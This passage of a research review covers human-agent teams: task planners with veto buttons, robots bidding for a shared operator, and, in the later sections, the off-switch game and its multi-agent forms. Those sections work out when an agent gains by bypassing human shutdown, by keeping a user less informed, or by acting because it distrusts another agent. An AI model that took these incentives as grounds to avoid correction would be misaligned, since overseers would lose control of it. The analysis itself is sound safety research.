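The problem also occurs in workplaces. A manager in *From Tool to Agent*, a 2026 study of workplace AI, complained about workers who ignored the system's assignments because "it breaks everything for everyone else". The same study found that workers had little say in those assignments and no easy way to negotiate exceptions. A veto would partly provide such a way.

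### Would people have ignored a planner they could not refuse?

Ramchurn and colleagues believe that the players would have ignored the plan if they couldn't refuse assignments. If so, the veto does the team very little harm, because the players wouldn't have carried out those assignments anyway, and a refusal at least gives the planner early notice. The idea is plausible, since some people interviewed for *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) strongly resisted being directed by an agent at work.

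But both sessions with the planner had the reject button, so the trial cannot show what would have happened without it. Players also sometimes ignored the planner even though they had the button. Of the 17 assignments that paired distant players, the players rejected 11, silently ignored five and followed one. One pair agreed to ignore all further instructions after the planner interrupted them.

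*In-the-loop or on-the-loop?* (Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up study, provides some indirect evidence on whether the veto kept players cooperative. In its two sessions, headquarters had to approve every plan and could edit it first, and a player's refusal was now only a request to headquarters. If the veto had kept players cooperative, more of them should have ignored their assignments. Instead, they accepted 30 of the 39 assignments that headquarters approved, refused one and left eight (21%) without a full reply, compared with about a third in the earlier study.

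This is only weak evidence against the claim. Headquarters could remove interruptions before the players saw them, the screens were better, and the players may have taken a plan more seriously because a person had approved it. Fischer and colleagues mention the new screens and differences between the groups as possible explanations.

The follow-up also shows that compliance is a poor measure of how well the team does. The share of assignments that players completed rose from 42% to 72%, but the share of targets rescued stayed about the same, at 70%. Headquarters could now override the planner effectively, but as in DEFACTO, human input could make the result worse. In one session, a coordinator called the first plan "stupid" and replaced three of its four targets with ones close to the cloud. The players rescued only one of those three targets, and two players "died".

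Researchers could test the claim directly by randomly assigning teams to three versions of the game. The first would have a working reject button, the second would have no button, and the third would have a button whose refusals the planner records but ignores when planning. If the claim is right, players without a button should ignore more assignments and their teams should rescue fewer targets. The third version would show whether people cooperate because they had a say or because they get assignments that suit them better. Each team of eight yields only one team score, so the experiment would need many teams.

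The closest existing experiments are about forecasts. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) repeated the comparison with 180 people. Of those who could adjust the model's predictions, 73.9% chose to rely on it, compared with 51.1% of those who could not. Showing people how the model worked made no significant difference.

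These results make the claim more credible, but adjusting a forecast is closer to an override than to a veto, and no teammate has to wait for the adjusted forecast. Experiments in which software directs people are still rare. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026), a review of experimental studies, counts two in which the AI managed others and 32 in which it advised them.

### Planning for refusals in advance

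If refusals are predictable, the planner can avoid some of them. Wu, Ramchurn and colleagues (2015), in *Agile Planning for Real-World Disaster Response*, added to the planner a probability that each group of players will refuse a given plan, and a penalty *C* for each refusal. Suppose Maya refuses the casualty with probability *p*, Omar always accepts, and *C* is 1. Asking Maya first is worth

(1 − p) · 18 + p · (17 − 1) = 18 − 2p,

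and asking Omar first is worth 17. If Maya refuses more than half the time, the planner should ask Omar first, although Maya is the better choice when she is willing.

With eight players and up to three refusals each, keeping track of refusals multiplies the number of states by 6,561. The planner therefore works in two passes. It first plans as if nobody will refuse, then revises that plan by adding responses to the likely refusals and lowering the value of assignments that people tend to turn down. In simulations, this scored at least 28 points more, out of a possible 170, than making a new plan after each refusal.

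The researchers then tried each method once with people. With the older method, players refused eight times and completed 75% of the tasks in 19 minutes. With the new one, players never refused and completed 80% in 17 minutes. Two runs cannot establish which method is better, but the lack of refusals is what one would expect from a planner that keeps existing pairs together.

Players then influence the plan without having to use their veto. But people who rarely refuse may get the work that others turn down. Omar would get the casualties because Maya often says no, even if he likes the work no better than she does. The model also limits how often each player can refuse before it counts the next assignment as accepted. Real players can still ignore an assignment after using up their refusals, so under a strict limit they may silently ignore assignments they would otherwise have refused.

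*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) models non-compliance more generally. It assumes that a person follows a recommendation with probability θ and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The planner looks for the advice that gives the best result under that assumption, which may differ from the best plan for someone who always obeys. The difference can be large. In AtomicOrchid, players followed one in 17 assignments with a distant partner, so if ignoring an assignment achieves nothing, a rescue worth 10 that needs such a partner is worth only about 0.6 on average. Under the same condition, a rescue worth 5 for an existing pair that has just finished a task is worth about 4.6.

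### Supervising drones with an override that the planner can use

In the first AtomicOrchid trial, the commander's overrides bypassed the planner. *A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments* (Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that turns an override into a constraint, as the game does with a refusal. Two people supervise six simulated drones that search a disaster area. One mainly watches the camera images and labels targets, while the other creates search tasks and assigns drones to them.

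In the shared version, an algorithm called max-sum proposes the allocation. It passes numbers back and forth between drones and tasks to estimate how much each assignment would contribute, then picks the best one for each drone. If the user assigns a drone by hand, the system deletes that drone's other options and the algorithm plans the remaining drones around the user's choice. A refusal in AtomicOrchid, by contrast, rules out only one target for a player.

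Forty people took part, in 20 pairs. Each pair did four runs of up to ten minutes, two with manual allocation and two with shared allocation. In one run of each kind, three of the six drones dropped out at unexpected moments. There were 20 targets to find.

Shared allocation reduced users' effort but did not significantly change the number of targets found. Users made about five assignments by hand per run, compared with about 26 under manual allocation. In runs where drones dropped out, users made 32 fewer mouse clicks on average with shared allocation. Pairs in those runs completed an average of 5.9 tasks with shared allocation and 2.6 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). Targets found are a better measure of the team outcome than tasks completed, because users created the tasks themselves.

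The users who planned the search rated their workload higher with shared allocation than with manual allocation when there were no drop-outs (35.2 against 28.9), but almost the same when there were (29.9 against 31.0). Some of this change may be due to fatigue or practice, because with each method the pairs did the run without drop-outs first. Order is less likely to have affected the comparison between methods, since half the pairs began with each.

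Interviews suggest that the extra work arose partly because some users did not always agree with the algorithm's new allocations and so kept checking them. When they moved one drone, the algorithm also sometimes rearranged the others in ways they then had to correct. An override that the planner takes into account avoids contradictory instructions, but like a refusal in AtomicOrchid, it can change assignments that nobody objected to. Some users took a simpler approach and sent two drones to an important area in case one dropped out.

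## Several robots sharing one operator of unknown skill

DEFACTO's designers proposed measuring a commander in trial runs before choosing a strategy. A team can also learn during the work how good its operator is. In *Coordinated Multi-Agent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* (Sellner, Heger and colleagues, 2006), robots modelled their own and the operator's performance on each subtask and used these models to decide when to ask for help. In *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator* (Costen, Gautier and colleagues, 2024), several robots bid for one person's help, and each bid includes a reward for what the request will reveal about that person.

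Operators differ in when they intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to watch a simulated robot explore tunnels and to set a waypoint for it when it seemed to be struggling. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than people with more experience, who gave the robot more time to free itself. The size of the difference is uncertain because only five participants were experienced and each run allowed one intervention. Still, a planner that assumes the same success rate for every operator will probably be wrong about many of them.

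### A shared belief about the operator

Costen and colleagues describe the operator by hidden traits θ, such as attention or proficiency, each a number between 0 and 1. The robots know their own success rates but not θ. The operator's chance of success at a task is a polynomial in θ, for example 0.1 + 0.9θ. All the robots share one probability distribution over θ, their belief, and update it by Bayes' rule whenever the operator helps one of them:

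P(θ | outcome) ∝ P(outcome | θ) · P(θ).

A belief that starts as a polynomial stays one, so the computer can calculate its mean and variance exactly.

If every value of θ is equally likely at first, the operator has a 55% chance of success at the task above. A success raises the mean of θ from 0.5 to 0.64, and a failure lowers it to 0.33. If another robot has a task at which the operator's chance of success is 0.05 + 0.8θ, its estimate of that chance rises from 45% to 56% after the success, or falls to 32% after the failure, even though the operator has never helped that robot.

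### How a robot turns the belief into a bid

An exact plan for the team would have to cover every combination of the robots' situations, and their number grows exponentially with each robot. Each robot therefore plans for itself, as if the operator were always free. It draws a possible θ from the belief, simulates a few steps with that operator, repeats this many times and averages the results for each first action. The simulations are short because other robots' observations will soon change the belief anyway. Beyond the last simulated step, the robot assumes that it will work alone. Its bid is

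bid = (best expected value if the operator acts) − (best expected value if the robot acts alone).

A central controller sends the operator to the robot with the highest positive bid, and the others carry on alone. If bids are equal, the lowest-numbered robot wins. The controller then updates the shared belief, and the next round begins.

A robot that plans this way ignores whatever the other robots could learn from its request, and the short simulations also miss much of its own later benefit. Costen and colleagues correct for both by changing the reward that the robot uses in its simulations:

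R_new = (1 − α) · R + α · [ variance of θ now − expected variance of θ afterwards ].

The weight α runs from 0, where only the direct benefit counts, to 1, where only learning counts.

### What one request is worth

In a simpler invented case, the operator is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. A skilled operator succeeds 90% of the time and an unskilled one 30%, so the expected success rate is 60%. A robot alone succeeds 65% of the time. If a completed task is worth 100 points, asking the operator once yields 5 fewer points on average than letting the robot work alone.

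| Result of the request | Probability | Chance that the operator is skilled | Expected success rate | Best choice for the next task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 60% | 75% | 75% | Ask, and gain 10 points |
| Failure | 40% | 12.5% | 37.5% | Work alone, and gain nothing |

The result therefore adds 0.6 × 10 = 6 points on average to each later task, so one later task is enough to justify the request. If the robots keep updating their belief, the gain rises to about 8.6 points for the second later task. It would be 12.5 points if they knew the operator's skill for certain.

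Now suppose six robots have one task each, and the tasks come one after another. A robot that counted only its own score would not ask, because it has no later task in which to use what it learns. But if the first robot asks and shares the result, the team loses 5 points on that task and gains at least 6 on each of the other five, for a net gain of at least 25. The gain is this large only because the tasks come one after another. All the robots can use the information at once, but only one at a time can use the operator. If the other five tasks came up at the same moment, the team would gain 6 points on them instead of 30, and the net gain would be only 1.

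The variance bonus can make the first robot ask. If θ is 1 for a skilled operator and 0 for an unskilled one, the request reduces the variance from 0.25 to 0.156 on average. If completing the task is worth 1, the direct loss is 0.05, and the robot makes a positive bid when α is above 0.35. If completing it is worth 100, α must be above 0.98. A designer therefore has to consider the scale of the rewards when choosing α.

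### Two tests in simulation

The first test had two robots with ten tasks each. Most of the first robot's tasks had low rewards but could reveal a lot about the operator, and two of the second robot's tasks had high rewards and depended on the same operator trait. With α between 0.4 and 0.6, the bidding system collected about as much reward as a joint planner, which treated both robots as one problem. The bidding system took two minutes per decision, while the joint planner took 10.5. Lower values of α led to too few informative requests, and higher values led to too few useful ones. With three robots, the joint planner took about 193 minutes.

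Costen and colleagues designed these tasks so that requests that carried little penalty for one robot would help the other, so the bonus should be unusually valuable here. The joint planner is also an approximation that had limited time, so matching it doesn't show that the bids were close to the best possible.

In the second test, four robots crossed a simulated city along routes of eight segments. A robot that failed on a segment was stuck until the operator freed it. On some segments the operator could take it to the end, and on others only back to the start. Each attempt carried a penalty of 2 points, entering a failed state 4, and help from the operator 0.75. The baseline, from *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (2021), calculates an index of need for each robot before the work begins and assigns the operator to the robot with the highest index. It assumes the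 operator's success rates are known.

The average reward was −132.07 with bidding and −200.44 with the baseline, so bidding reduced the losses by about a third. Bidding also did better than the baseline on a five-by-five grid for every team size from two to eight robots, although the average reward per robot fell as more robots shared the operator.

This is good evidence that fixed assumptions about an operator can hurt performance badly when they are wrong. It is weaker evidence for the information bonus, because the bidding system also replanned at every step and used only α = 0.99 in the second test. Both tests used simulated operators whose θ never changed.

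### Learned models of real operators

*Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (Genua, Boguslavskii and Li, 2026) tested a related method with 20 people in pairs. A nursing robot collected medicines while both people solved Sudoku puzzles, one at a remote screen and the other in the room with an augmented-reality headset. When the robot failed, for instance because it could not grasp a box, it had to choose which person to interrupt.

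The system kept upper and lower bounds on each person's physical ability, cognitive ability and responsiveness, and narrowed them after each repair. It then assigned each failure to a person based on these estimates, the urgency of the failure, the person's past speed and their share of the repair time so far. Compared with random assignment, it raised the share of failures repaired within the time limit from 69% to 85%, and reduced the total time the robot spent waiting from 313 to 258 seconds. The difference between the two people's repair times fell from 132 to 34 seconds, and they solved puzzles at the same rate as before.

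Random assignment is an easy baseline to beat, however. Under random assignment, the person in the room met the limit 99% of the time and the remote operator only 40.5%, so a fixed rule that favoured the person in the room might have achieved much of the same improvement without learning anything about individuals.

An operator's reliability also matters after they answer. Waymo's driverless cars ask remote assistants for information and can reject their advice. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, says a Waymo car in Austin stopped in January 2026 and asked whether it was behind a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly replied "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were out.

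Suppose a car's own sensors give an 80% chance that the signals are active. If assistants are right 90% of the time, a "No" still leaves a 31% chance that the signals are active, which is far too high for the car to keep driving. If assistants are right 70% of the time, the chance is 63%. A car that treats the answer as certain ignores its own sensor data, and a belief about the assistant's reliability would prevent that.

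### Operators who tire

*Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models*, an earlier paper by Costen, Rigter and colleagues, included fatigue among the hidden factors in its model for a single operator. The 2024 auction instead assumes constant operator performance during a run, and modelling changes in performance is left to future work.

Under that assumption, a good record makes the team slow to notice a decline in the operator's reliability. If the operator is either 90% or 30% reliable, then after five successes in a row the robots need three consecutive failures before they prefer to work alone. After ten successes, they need six. The successes also lead the robots to send more requests, which may be what tires the operator.

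Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, include the person's accumulated workload in the state of the decision process. Their simulated people improve briefly and then decline. In one example session of 100 cases, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks near 100% after five cases handed to the person, and falls to 85% after about 38 and 70% by the end. The planner can therefore give a difficult case to a rested person and a similar, later case to the AI. On four image datasets, the method was more accurate than those that assume constant skill, whatever share of the cases went to the person.

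The people in training and testing followed the same general type of curve, so the result depends on real fatigue having roughly that shape. The model also has no recovery within a session, and a planner that counted only requests would treat an operator as equally tired before and after a break. Breaks would matter in practice. Aurora (2026), which develops driverless trucks, told a US senator that its remote assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks away from their desks.

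### Requests made to test a person

When the first of the six robots asks for help, the expected result is worse than if it worked alone. The operator interrupts other work for a task the robot would probably have done better, and whoever needs that task done bears the risk. This may be acceptable for fetching a box, but less so for bringing medicine to a patient. Limiting such requests to tasks where a mistake does little harm would keep most of the benefit.

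The variance bonus can also reward asking for help when the robot can't use what it learns about the operator. Suppose a robot succeeds 95% of the time alone, while even a skilled operator succeeds only 90% of the time. Nothing the robot could learn about the operator would make help worthwhile, but if a completed task is worth 1 and α is above 0.79, the robot would still ask. The bonus is also just as large for the last task of the day, when no tasks remain that day to benefit from what the robot learns. The value-of-information calculation that Dong and colleagues used for questions avoids this problem, but applying it to a whole team would take more computation.

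Genua and colleagues separated testing from the work. For 20 minutes before the evaluation, the robot gave failures to the two people in turn and learned from the results. An open trial like this is fairer to operators because they know its purpose, but it takes staff time and its estimates of their skill can go out of date.

One unlucky test can also exclude a good operator. After a single failure in the example, the robots stop asking for help, although the operator still has a one-in-eight chance of being skilled. Three successes in a row would make the robots start asking again, but the operator, like an excluded commander in DEFACTO, gets no chance to succeed unless the information bonus is large enough to prompt new requests. The operator also has little control in this design, because the controller chooses which robot they help and the planner assumes which action they will take.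 Letting operators take over a robot without waiting for its bid would give them back some control and give the team new evidence about their skill.

### Operators who know they are being measured

A learned model rates operators by whatever its designers count as success. Genua and colleagues count a repair as successful if it is finished within a time limit, which is shorter for urgent failures. An operator could therefore improve their rating by hurrying, even if the repair was careless. An operator who wanted fewer interruptions could work slowly, which would lower the expected reward of assigning them the next failure.

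Real operators often know that they are being measured. Aurora records each remote-assistance session under the assistant's user ID and keeps metrics on their efficiency and performance. The office workers who arrived early because of Electric Elves showed that people adapt to such systems. Designers could check a sample of finished repairs for quality and tell operators what the score affects. Asking operators to rate themselves would not solve the problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, found that confidence stayed flat across tasks while defect detection varied substantially.

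### Robots that compete for attention

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. How often the cars compete for an assistant is not public. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Waymo and six other companies refused to disclose how often assistants intervene.

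The robots pay nothing for their bids in the auction. This works because the same designers programmed all of the robots to serve one team. If two hospital wards ran their own robots and shared an operator, each ward would have a reason to exaggerate its bids. Even without exaggerated bids, the robots can interfere with each other because each plans as if the operator will be free whenever it needs help. A robot may put off a request and then find the operator busy.

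Wang and colleagues measured what agents lose by ignoring each other in this way. They compared their method, which accounts for how much each question delays other tasks, with the same method without that accounting. Agents using the second version asked too often and searched their records too little, because they ignored that a successful search also leaves the person free to help others. Accounting for the delay reduced total costs by 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48. With language-model agents and expensive searches, it saved 11.2% when the person was rarely available but nothing when the person was always available. The 11.2% is an average over only ten groups of tasks, and savings varied widely among them, although the model predicted a similar saving of 9.4%.

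The charge also depends on a good estimate of when the person is available. When the planner underestimated availability by 20 percentage points, agents that ignored each other did slightly better.

An operator's attention can be scarce even if they never make mistakes. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a system that can let a language model answer a question or refer it to a queue of experts. Each referral brings a correct answer, reveals whether the model was right, and lengthens the queue. The system refers a question when the expected harm from a wrong answer exceeds the burden of review, including delays to later questions. Because it gets no feedback on questions it doesn't refer, it starts with a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy and refers more questions at first. On medical questions, accounting for the queue made no difference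 when experts cleared each referral before the next question arrived, but greatly reduced losses when they fell behind.

Saketos and colleagues learn how reliable the AI is and assume perfect experts, while Costen and colleagues learn about the person and assume that the robots' success rates are known. A new team may not know how reliable its robots are or how skilled its operator is. If it overestimates its robots, it will ask the operator for help too rarely to learn how good the operator is.

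A person can also help decide which robot gets attention. In *HELP* (2026), two people supervise twelve robots. One walks the floor and the other controls robots remotely. Either the person on the floor or a predictive model can flag a robot for the remote operator to take over. This gives people more control over the allocation than an auction does, but makes it depend on what they notice. *Attune* (2026) recorded the eye movements of people watching several robots and found that their gaze patterns varied, so the same robot might get help sooner from one supervisor than from another.

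## The off-switch game with two agents and a fallible human

The bidding robots asked for help when an operator would probably do a task better. Sometimes a person wants to stop an agent altogether, but an agent that plans only for good results has little reason to allow this if it expects better results from continuing. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* whether an agent might be corrigible simply because it is unsure what people want, without a separate rule telling it to obey.

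### One agent that can wait for a human

Their game has one agent, one human and one possible action. The action is worth U to the human, who knows U but cannot write it down for the agent. The agent has only a probability distribution over U, and it receives the same payoff as the human. It moves first and has three choices:

- act at once, which bypasses the human and yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
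- announce the action and wait, after which the human either allows it (U) or switches the agent off (0).

If π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, the incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{ E[U], 0 }.

The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better of the agent's other two choices. A human who judges perfectly allows good actions and stops bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is then never negative, and is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

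Suppose the action is worth +10 with a chance of 0.6 and −8 with a chance of 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 3.2 = 2.8. A perfect judge would stop the action whenever it was bad, so waiting is worth 6. If the human judges correctly only with probability *p*, waiting is worth

0.6 · p · 10 − 0.4 · (1 − p) · 8 = 9.2p − 3.2.

This is more than 2.8 only if *p* is above about 0.65. Waiting for a human who is right 80% of the time is worth 4.16, so the agent should wait, but it should bypass a human who is right 60% of the time, because waiting is then worth only 2.32. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, and write that it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child an off-switch.

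The value of waiting for the human depends on which mistakes they make, as well as how many. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a formula in which the human's reliability can differ between good and bad actions. In the example, waiting gains 3.2 times the chance that the human stops a bad action and loses 6 times the chance that they stop a good one. A human who approves everything is right 60% of the time, but waiting for them is worth 2.8, the same as acting immediately. A human who stops every bad action but also half of the good ones is right 70% of the time, and waiting for them is worth only 3.

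### A confident agent needs a better human

The incentive to wait comes from the agent's uncertainty, so it shrinks as the agent becomes surer. If the agent thinks the action has a 0.9 chance of being good, instead of 0.6, it should wait only for a human who is right at least 92% of the time. At 0.99, the human must be right more than 99% of the time. A completely certain agent waits only for a human who is never wrong, and even then it gains nothing.

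That would do little harm if the agent's confidence were always justified, but a design fault could make it 99% sure when the true chance is still 0.6. If the human is right 95% of the time, waiting is actually worth 5.54 and acting 2.8, yet the agent acts because it estimates that most of the human's interventions would be mistaken. Carey (2017) makes this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider theory behind the game, in which an agent learns what a person values by interacting with them. The first version of an advanced system may well contain errors, and people need it to accept correction despite them. *New paper*, a summary of Carey's argument by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an alternative system that obeys shutdown commands as long as one small, verified module works, even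 if the system's beliefs about human values are wrong.

The pattern also holds for humans who err mostly when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model such a human with

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where a larger β means more mistakes. For an agent whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that waiting is best exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). Suppose μ is 3. With a σ of 6, the agent tolerates a β of up to 6, which means a human who judges an action worth 6 or −6 correctly 73% of the time. If the agent learns enough to halve σ, it tolerates a β of only 1.5, and the human has to judge the same action correctly 98% of the time.

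Designers could strengthen the agent's incentive to wait by making it more uncertain than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes it less useful. In their simulations, the agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched its evidence, and adding uncertainty reduced that value more when the agent had more actions to choose from. They also point out that in their game the agent can learn about U only from the human's decision. An agent with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

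### When the agent and the human know different things

An agent may bypass even a perfectly rational human if each knows something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants to delete some files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the agent knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

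| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the user has to decide from the version alone. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so the user refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so they agree, which gives an expected payoff of 1. The pair does better if the agent waits only with modern code and runs legacy code without asking, because running legacy code is worth +1 on average. A user who knows this plan can infer from the question that the code is modern, and then makes the right choice on either version. The expected payoff rises to 1.75.

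In this example, the agent shares the user's goal, and the user makes no mistakes given the information they have. The agent still takes one decision away from them, and they would have stopped the legacy code on version 2.0 if they had known about it. If the agent could tell the user which type of code it had, it could always wait, and the payoff would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always defer without loss if it can communicate everything it observes, or if it knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't. If the human knows nothing relevant beyond what the agent knows, the agent never needs to ask.

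Between these extremes, giving people more information can make the agent defer less. In a variant with three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the agent always waits if the user sees only the first digit, for a payoff of 1. If the user sees the full number, always waiting would yield 1.17, but running one type of code without asking yields 1.33. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which an agent that always waits will almost never wait once it can send one extra kind of message. The payoff never falls in these cases, provided that the human draws the right conclusions from being asked. If the human draws no conclusions from being asked, more information can lower the payoff, so an agent could have a reason to keep them less informed.

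A designer who measures only payoffs would count the change from 1.17 to 1.33 as an improvement, although the user now decides less despite knowing more.

### Two agents that share a supervisor

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) adds a second agent to the off-switch game. Each agent can take action α, take action β or ask the human to choose between them. The human follows a fixed strategy and doesn't reason about what the agents are planning, because a real supervisor is unlikely to understand an AI system's model of the world. The human chooses the best result still available with probability *p*, and otherwise the worst.

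Each agent's best choice now depends on the other's, so the model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither agent gains by changing alone. Dable-Heath and colleagues call a game corrigible if its only Nash equilibrium has both agents asking the human. If there were a second equilibrium, the agents might settle on it and leave the human out.

In one of their examples, two industrial robots don't know which resource each should process. Both receive the same payoff, and it depends on which of two games they are playing.

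| Agent 1, agent 2 | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| α, α | 3 | 3 |
| α, β | 4 | 1 |
| β, α | 1 | 4 |
| β, β | 2 | 2 |

Suppose both agents think the two games are equally likely. Without the human, they do best by both taking α, which is worth 3 in either game. If agent 2 asks while agent 1 takes α, the human chooses between 3 and 4 in game 1 and between 3 and 1 in game 2. The average payoff is 3.5 if the human judges well and 2 if they judge badly, so the expected value is 2 + 1.5p. By symmetry, the value is the same if only agent 1 asks. If both ask, the human can reach any of the four results, so the payoff is 4 if they judge well and 1 if they judge badly, with an expected value of 1 + 3p.

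Asking one question is better than asking none if 2 + 1.5*p* > 3, and asking two is better than asking one if 1 + 3*p* > 2 + 1.5*p*. Both conditions simplify to *p* > 2/3. Above this threshold, each agent should ask regardless of what the other does, and the game is corrigible. Below it, both agents take α. If the human is right 90% of the time, the team's expected payoff is 3 with no questions, 3.35 with one and 3.7 with two.

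Dable-Heath and colleagues draw a diagram of such results for each agent. The horizontal axis shows the agents' belief that they are in game 1, the vertical axis shows the human's rationality *p*, and the colour of each point shows what the agent does in equilibrium. The system is corrigible in the region where both agents ask the human. In this example, that region reaches its lowest point, *p* = 2/3, when the agents consider the two games equally likely, and it narrows towards perfect human rationality as they become sure of either game.

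When the agents think one game is more likely than the other, their thresholds for asking the human differ. If both are 90% sure that they are in game 1, agent 2 asks only if the human is right more than 82% of the time, while agent 1 requires more than 95%. With a human who is right 90% of the time, agent 2 asks and agent 1 acts alone. Agent 1's threshold is higher because bad advice to it would do more damage in game 1, where a wrong action by agent 1 loses the team 2 points and a wrong action by agent 2 loses 1. Dable-Heath and colleagues expect that agents which learn their supervisor's preferences will become more certain which game they are in and eventually stop asking.

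### An agent that asks more as the human gets worse

In another pair of diagrams, the agents are unsure whether they are in a game where α is best for both or one where their interests conflict. In the second game, the payoffs to agents 1 and 2 are (2, 3) if both take α, (3, 2) if only agent 2 takes β, (4, 1) if only agent 1 takes β, and (1, 4) if both take β. Whichever pair of actions they choose, one agent would gain by switching, so in equilibrium they have to randomise. In these diagrams, Dable-Heath and colleagues found a region where an agent asks the human more often as the human becomes less rational.

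When the agents are certain their interests conflict, the payoff equations imply that agent 1 asks with probability *p* and agent 2 with probability 2 − 2*p*, where *p* is the human's reliability and lies between 0.5 and 1. As reliability rises from 60% to 90%, agent 1's rate of asking also rises from 60% to 90%, but agent 2's falls from 80% to 20%. Each agent has to randomise so that the other has no reason to prefer one of its options. A more reliable human makes asking more attractive to agent 1, so agent 2 has to ask less and take β more to keep agent 1 indifferent.

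However, the equations give the agents payoffs that no supervisor could deliver. When both agents ask a human who judges well, each receives 4, although no pair of actions is worth 4 to both. A real supervisor would have to give one agent less, and the effect might be different in a model where the supervisor chose between them. The problem doesn't arise for the industrial robots, because they share every payoff.

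### Waiting while the other agent may act

Agents that would each wait if alone may not wait when other agents are present. Agrawal and colleagues call this emergent incorrigibility and illustrate it with two countries' cyber-defence systems that have detected a threat to undersea cables. An early version of their paper gives the payoffs.

| System 1, system 2 | 2 acts | 2 waits | 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
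| 1 acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| 1 waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| 1 is off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If system 2 is off, system 1 prefers waiting (5) to acting (4), so it is corrigible when alone. If system 2 acts, system 1 does better by acting too (3) than by waiting (2). Both waiting and both acting are therefore equilibria, although the second is worth only half as much to each country. System 1 should act if it thinks the chance that system 2 will wait is below one in three. It may bypass its own human just because it distrusts the other system, even if it has no doubts about that person's judgement.

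This conflict between countries is an illustration outside Agrawal and colleagues' main model, in which the agents share one true payoff. In that model, a group of individually corrigible agents stays corrigible if the payoffs from their separate actions add up. They describe this as a knife-edge result, because the group can become incorrigible when the actions interfere with or reinforce each other. If the human is perfectly rational and the agents are certain of the payoffs, waiting is never worse for either agent, however the actions combine. A human's mistakes therefore damage corrigibility more in a team than with a single agent, because they can trigger the agents' reactions to each other.

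### The Oversight Game

Human attention is scarce, so a supervisor also has to decide when to check. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), an agent's existing policy proposes an action at every step. A control layer then chooses whether to "play" (carry out the action) or "ask", while the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The human can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human is overseeing. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead, even if the human chose to oversee. Overman and Bayati rule out forced intervention to study when an agent has reason to defer voluntarily.

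Their main theorem compares asking with acting in a single state, while the human's policy and the agent's choices in every other state stay the same. It has two further conditions.

- The game is a Markov potential game. This means that the value to each player is the sum of a shared function Φ of both policies and a private term that depends only on the other player's policy: V_agent = Φ + U_agent(human's policy) and V_human = Φ + U_human(agent's policy).
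- In every state, the human's private term does not fall when the agent switches from asking to acting. Overman and Bayati call this the ask-burden assumption. It rules out a human who benefits from being asked in some way that Φ leaves out.

Under these conditions, if switching from asking to acting doesn't lower the agent's value, it doesn't lower the human's either. The agent's private term doesn't depend on its own choice, so if the agent's value doesn't fall, neither does Φ. The human's value is Φ plus a private term that doesn't fall either. So whenever acting would make the human worse off, it would make the agent worse off too. The agent may still ask more often than the human would like.

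The easiest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human the same reward. The theorem then means little more than that whatever raises this reward is good for both, and it protects the human only to the extent that the designer has included everything that matters in the reward. In the version that Overman and Bayati tested, the reward subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe action and a small one for each question and each check, so someone has to specify in advance which actions are unsafe. The human may also simply want a say in certain decisions, but this reward counts being asked only as a penalty.

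If the rewards are only approximately equal, the guarantee weakens quickly. When each player's reward differs from the shared one by at most κ per step, a switch that benefits the agent can lower the human's value by up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to one now. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 40.

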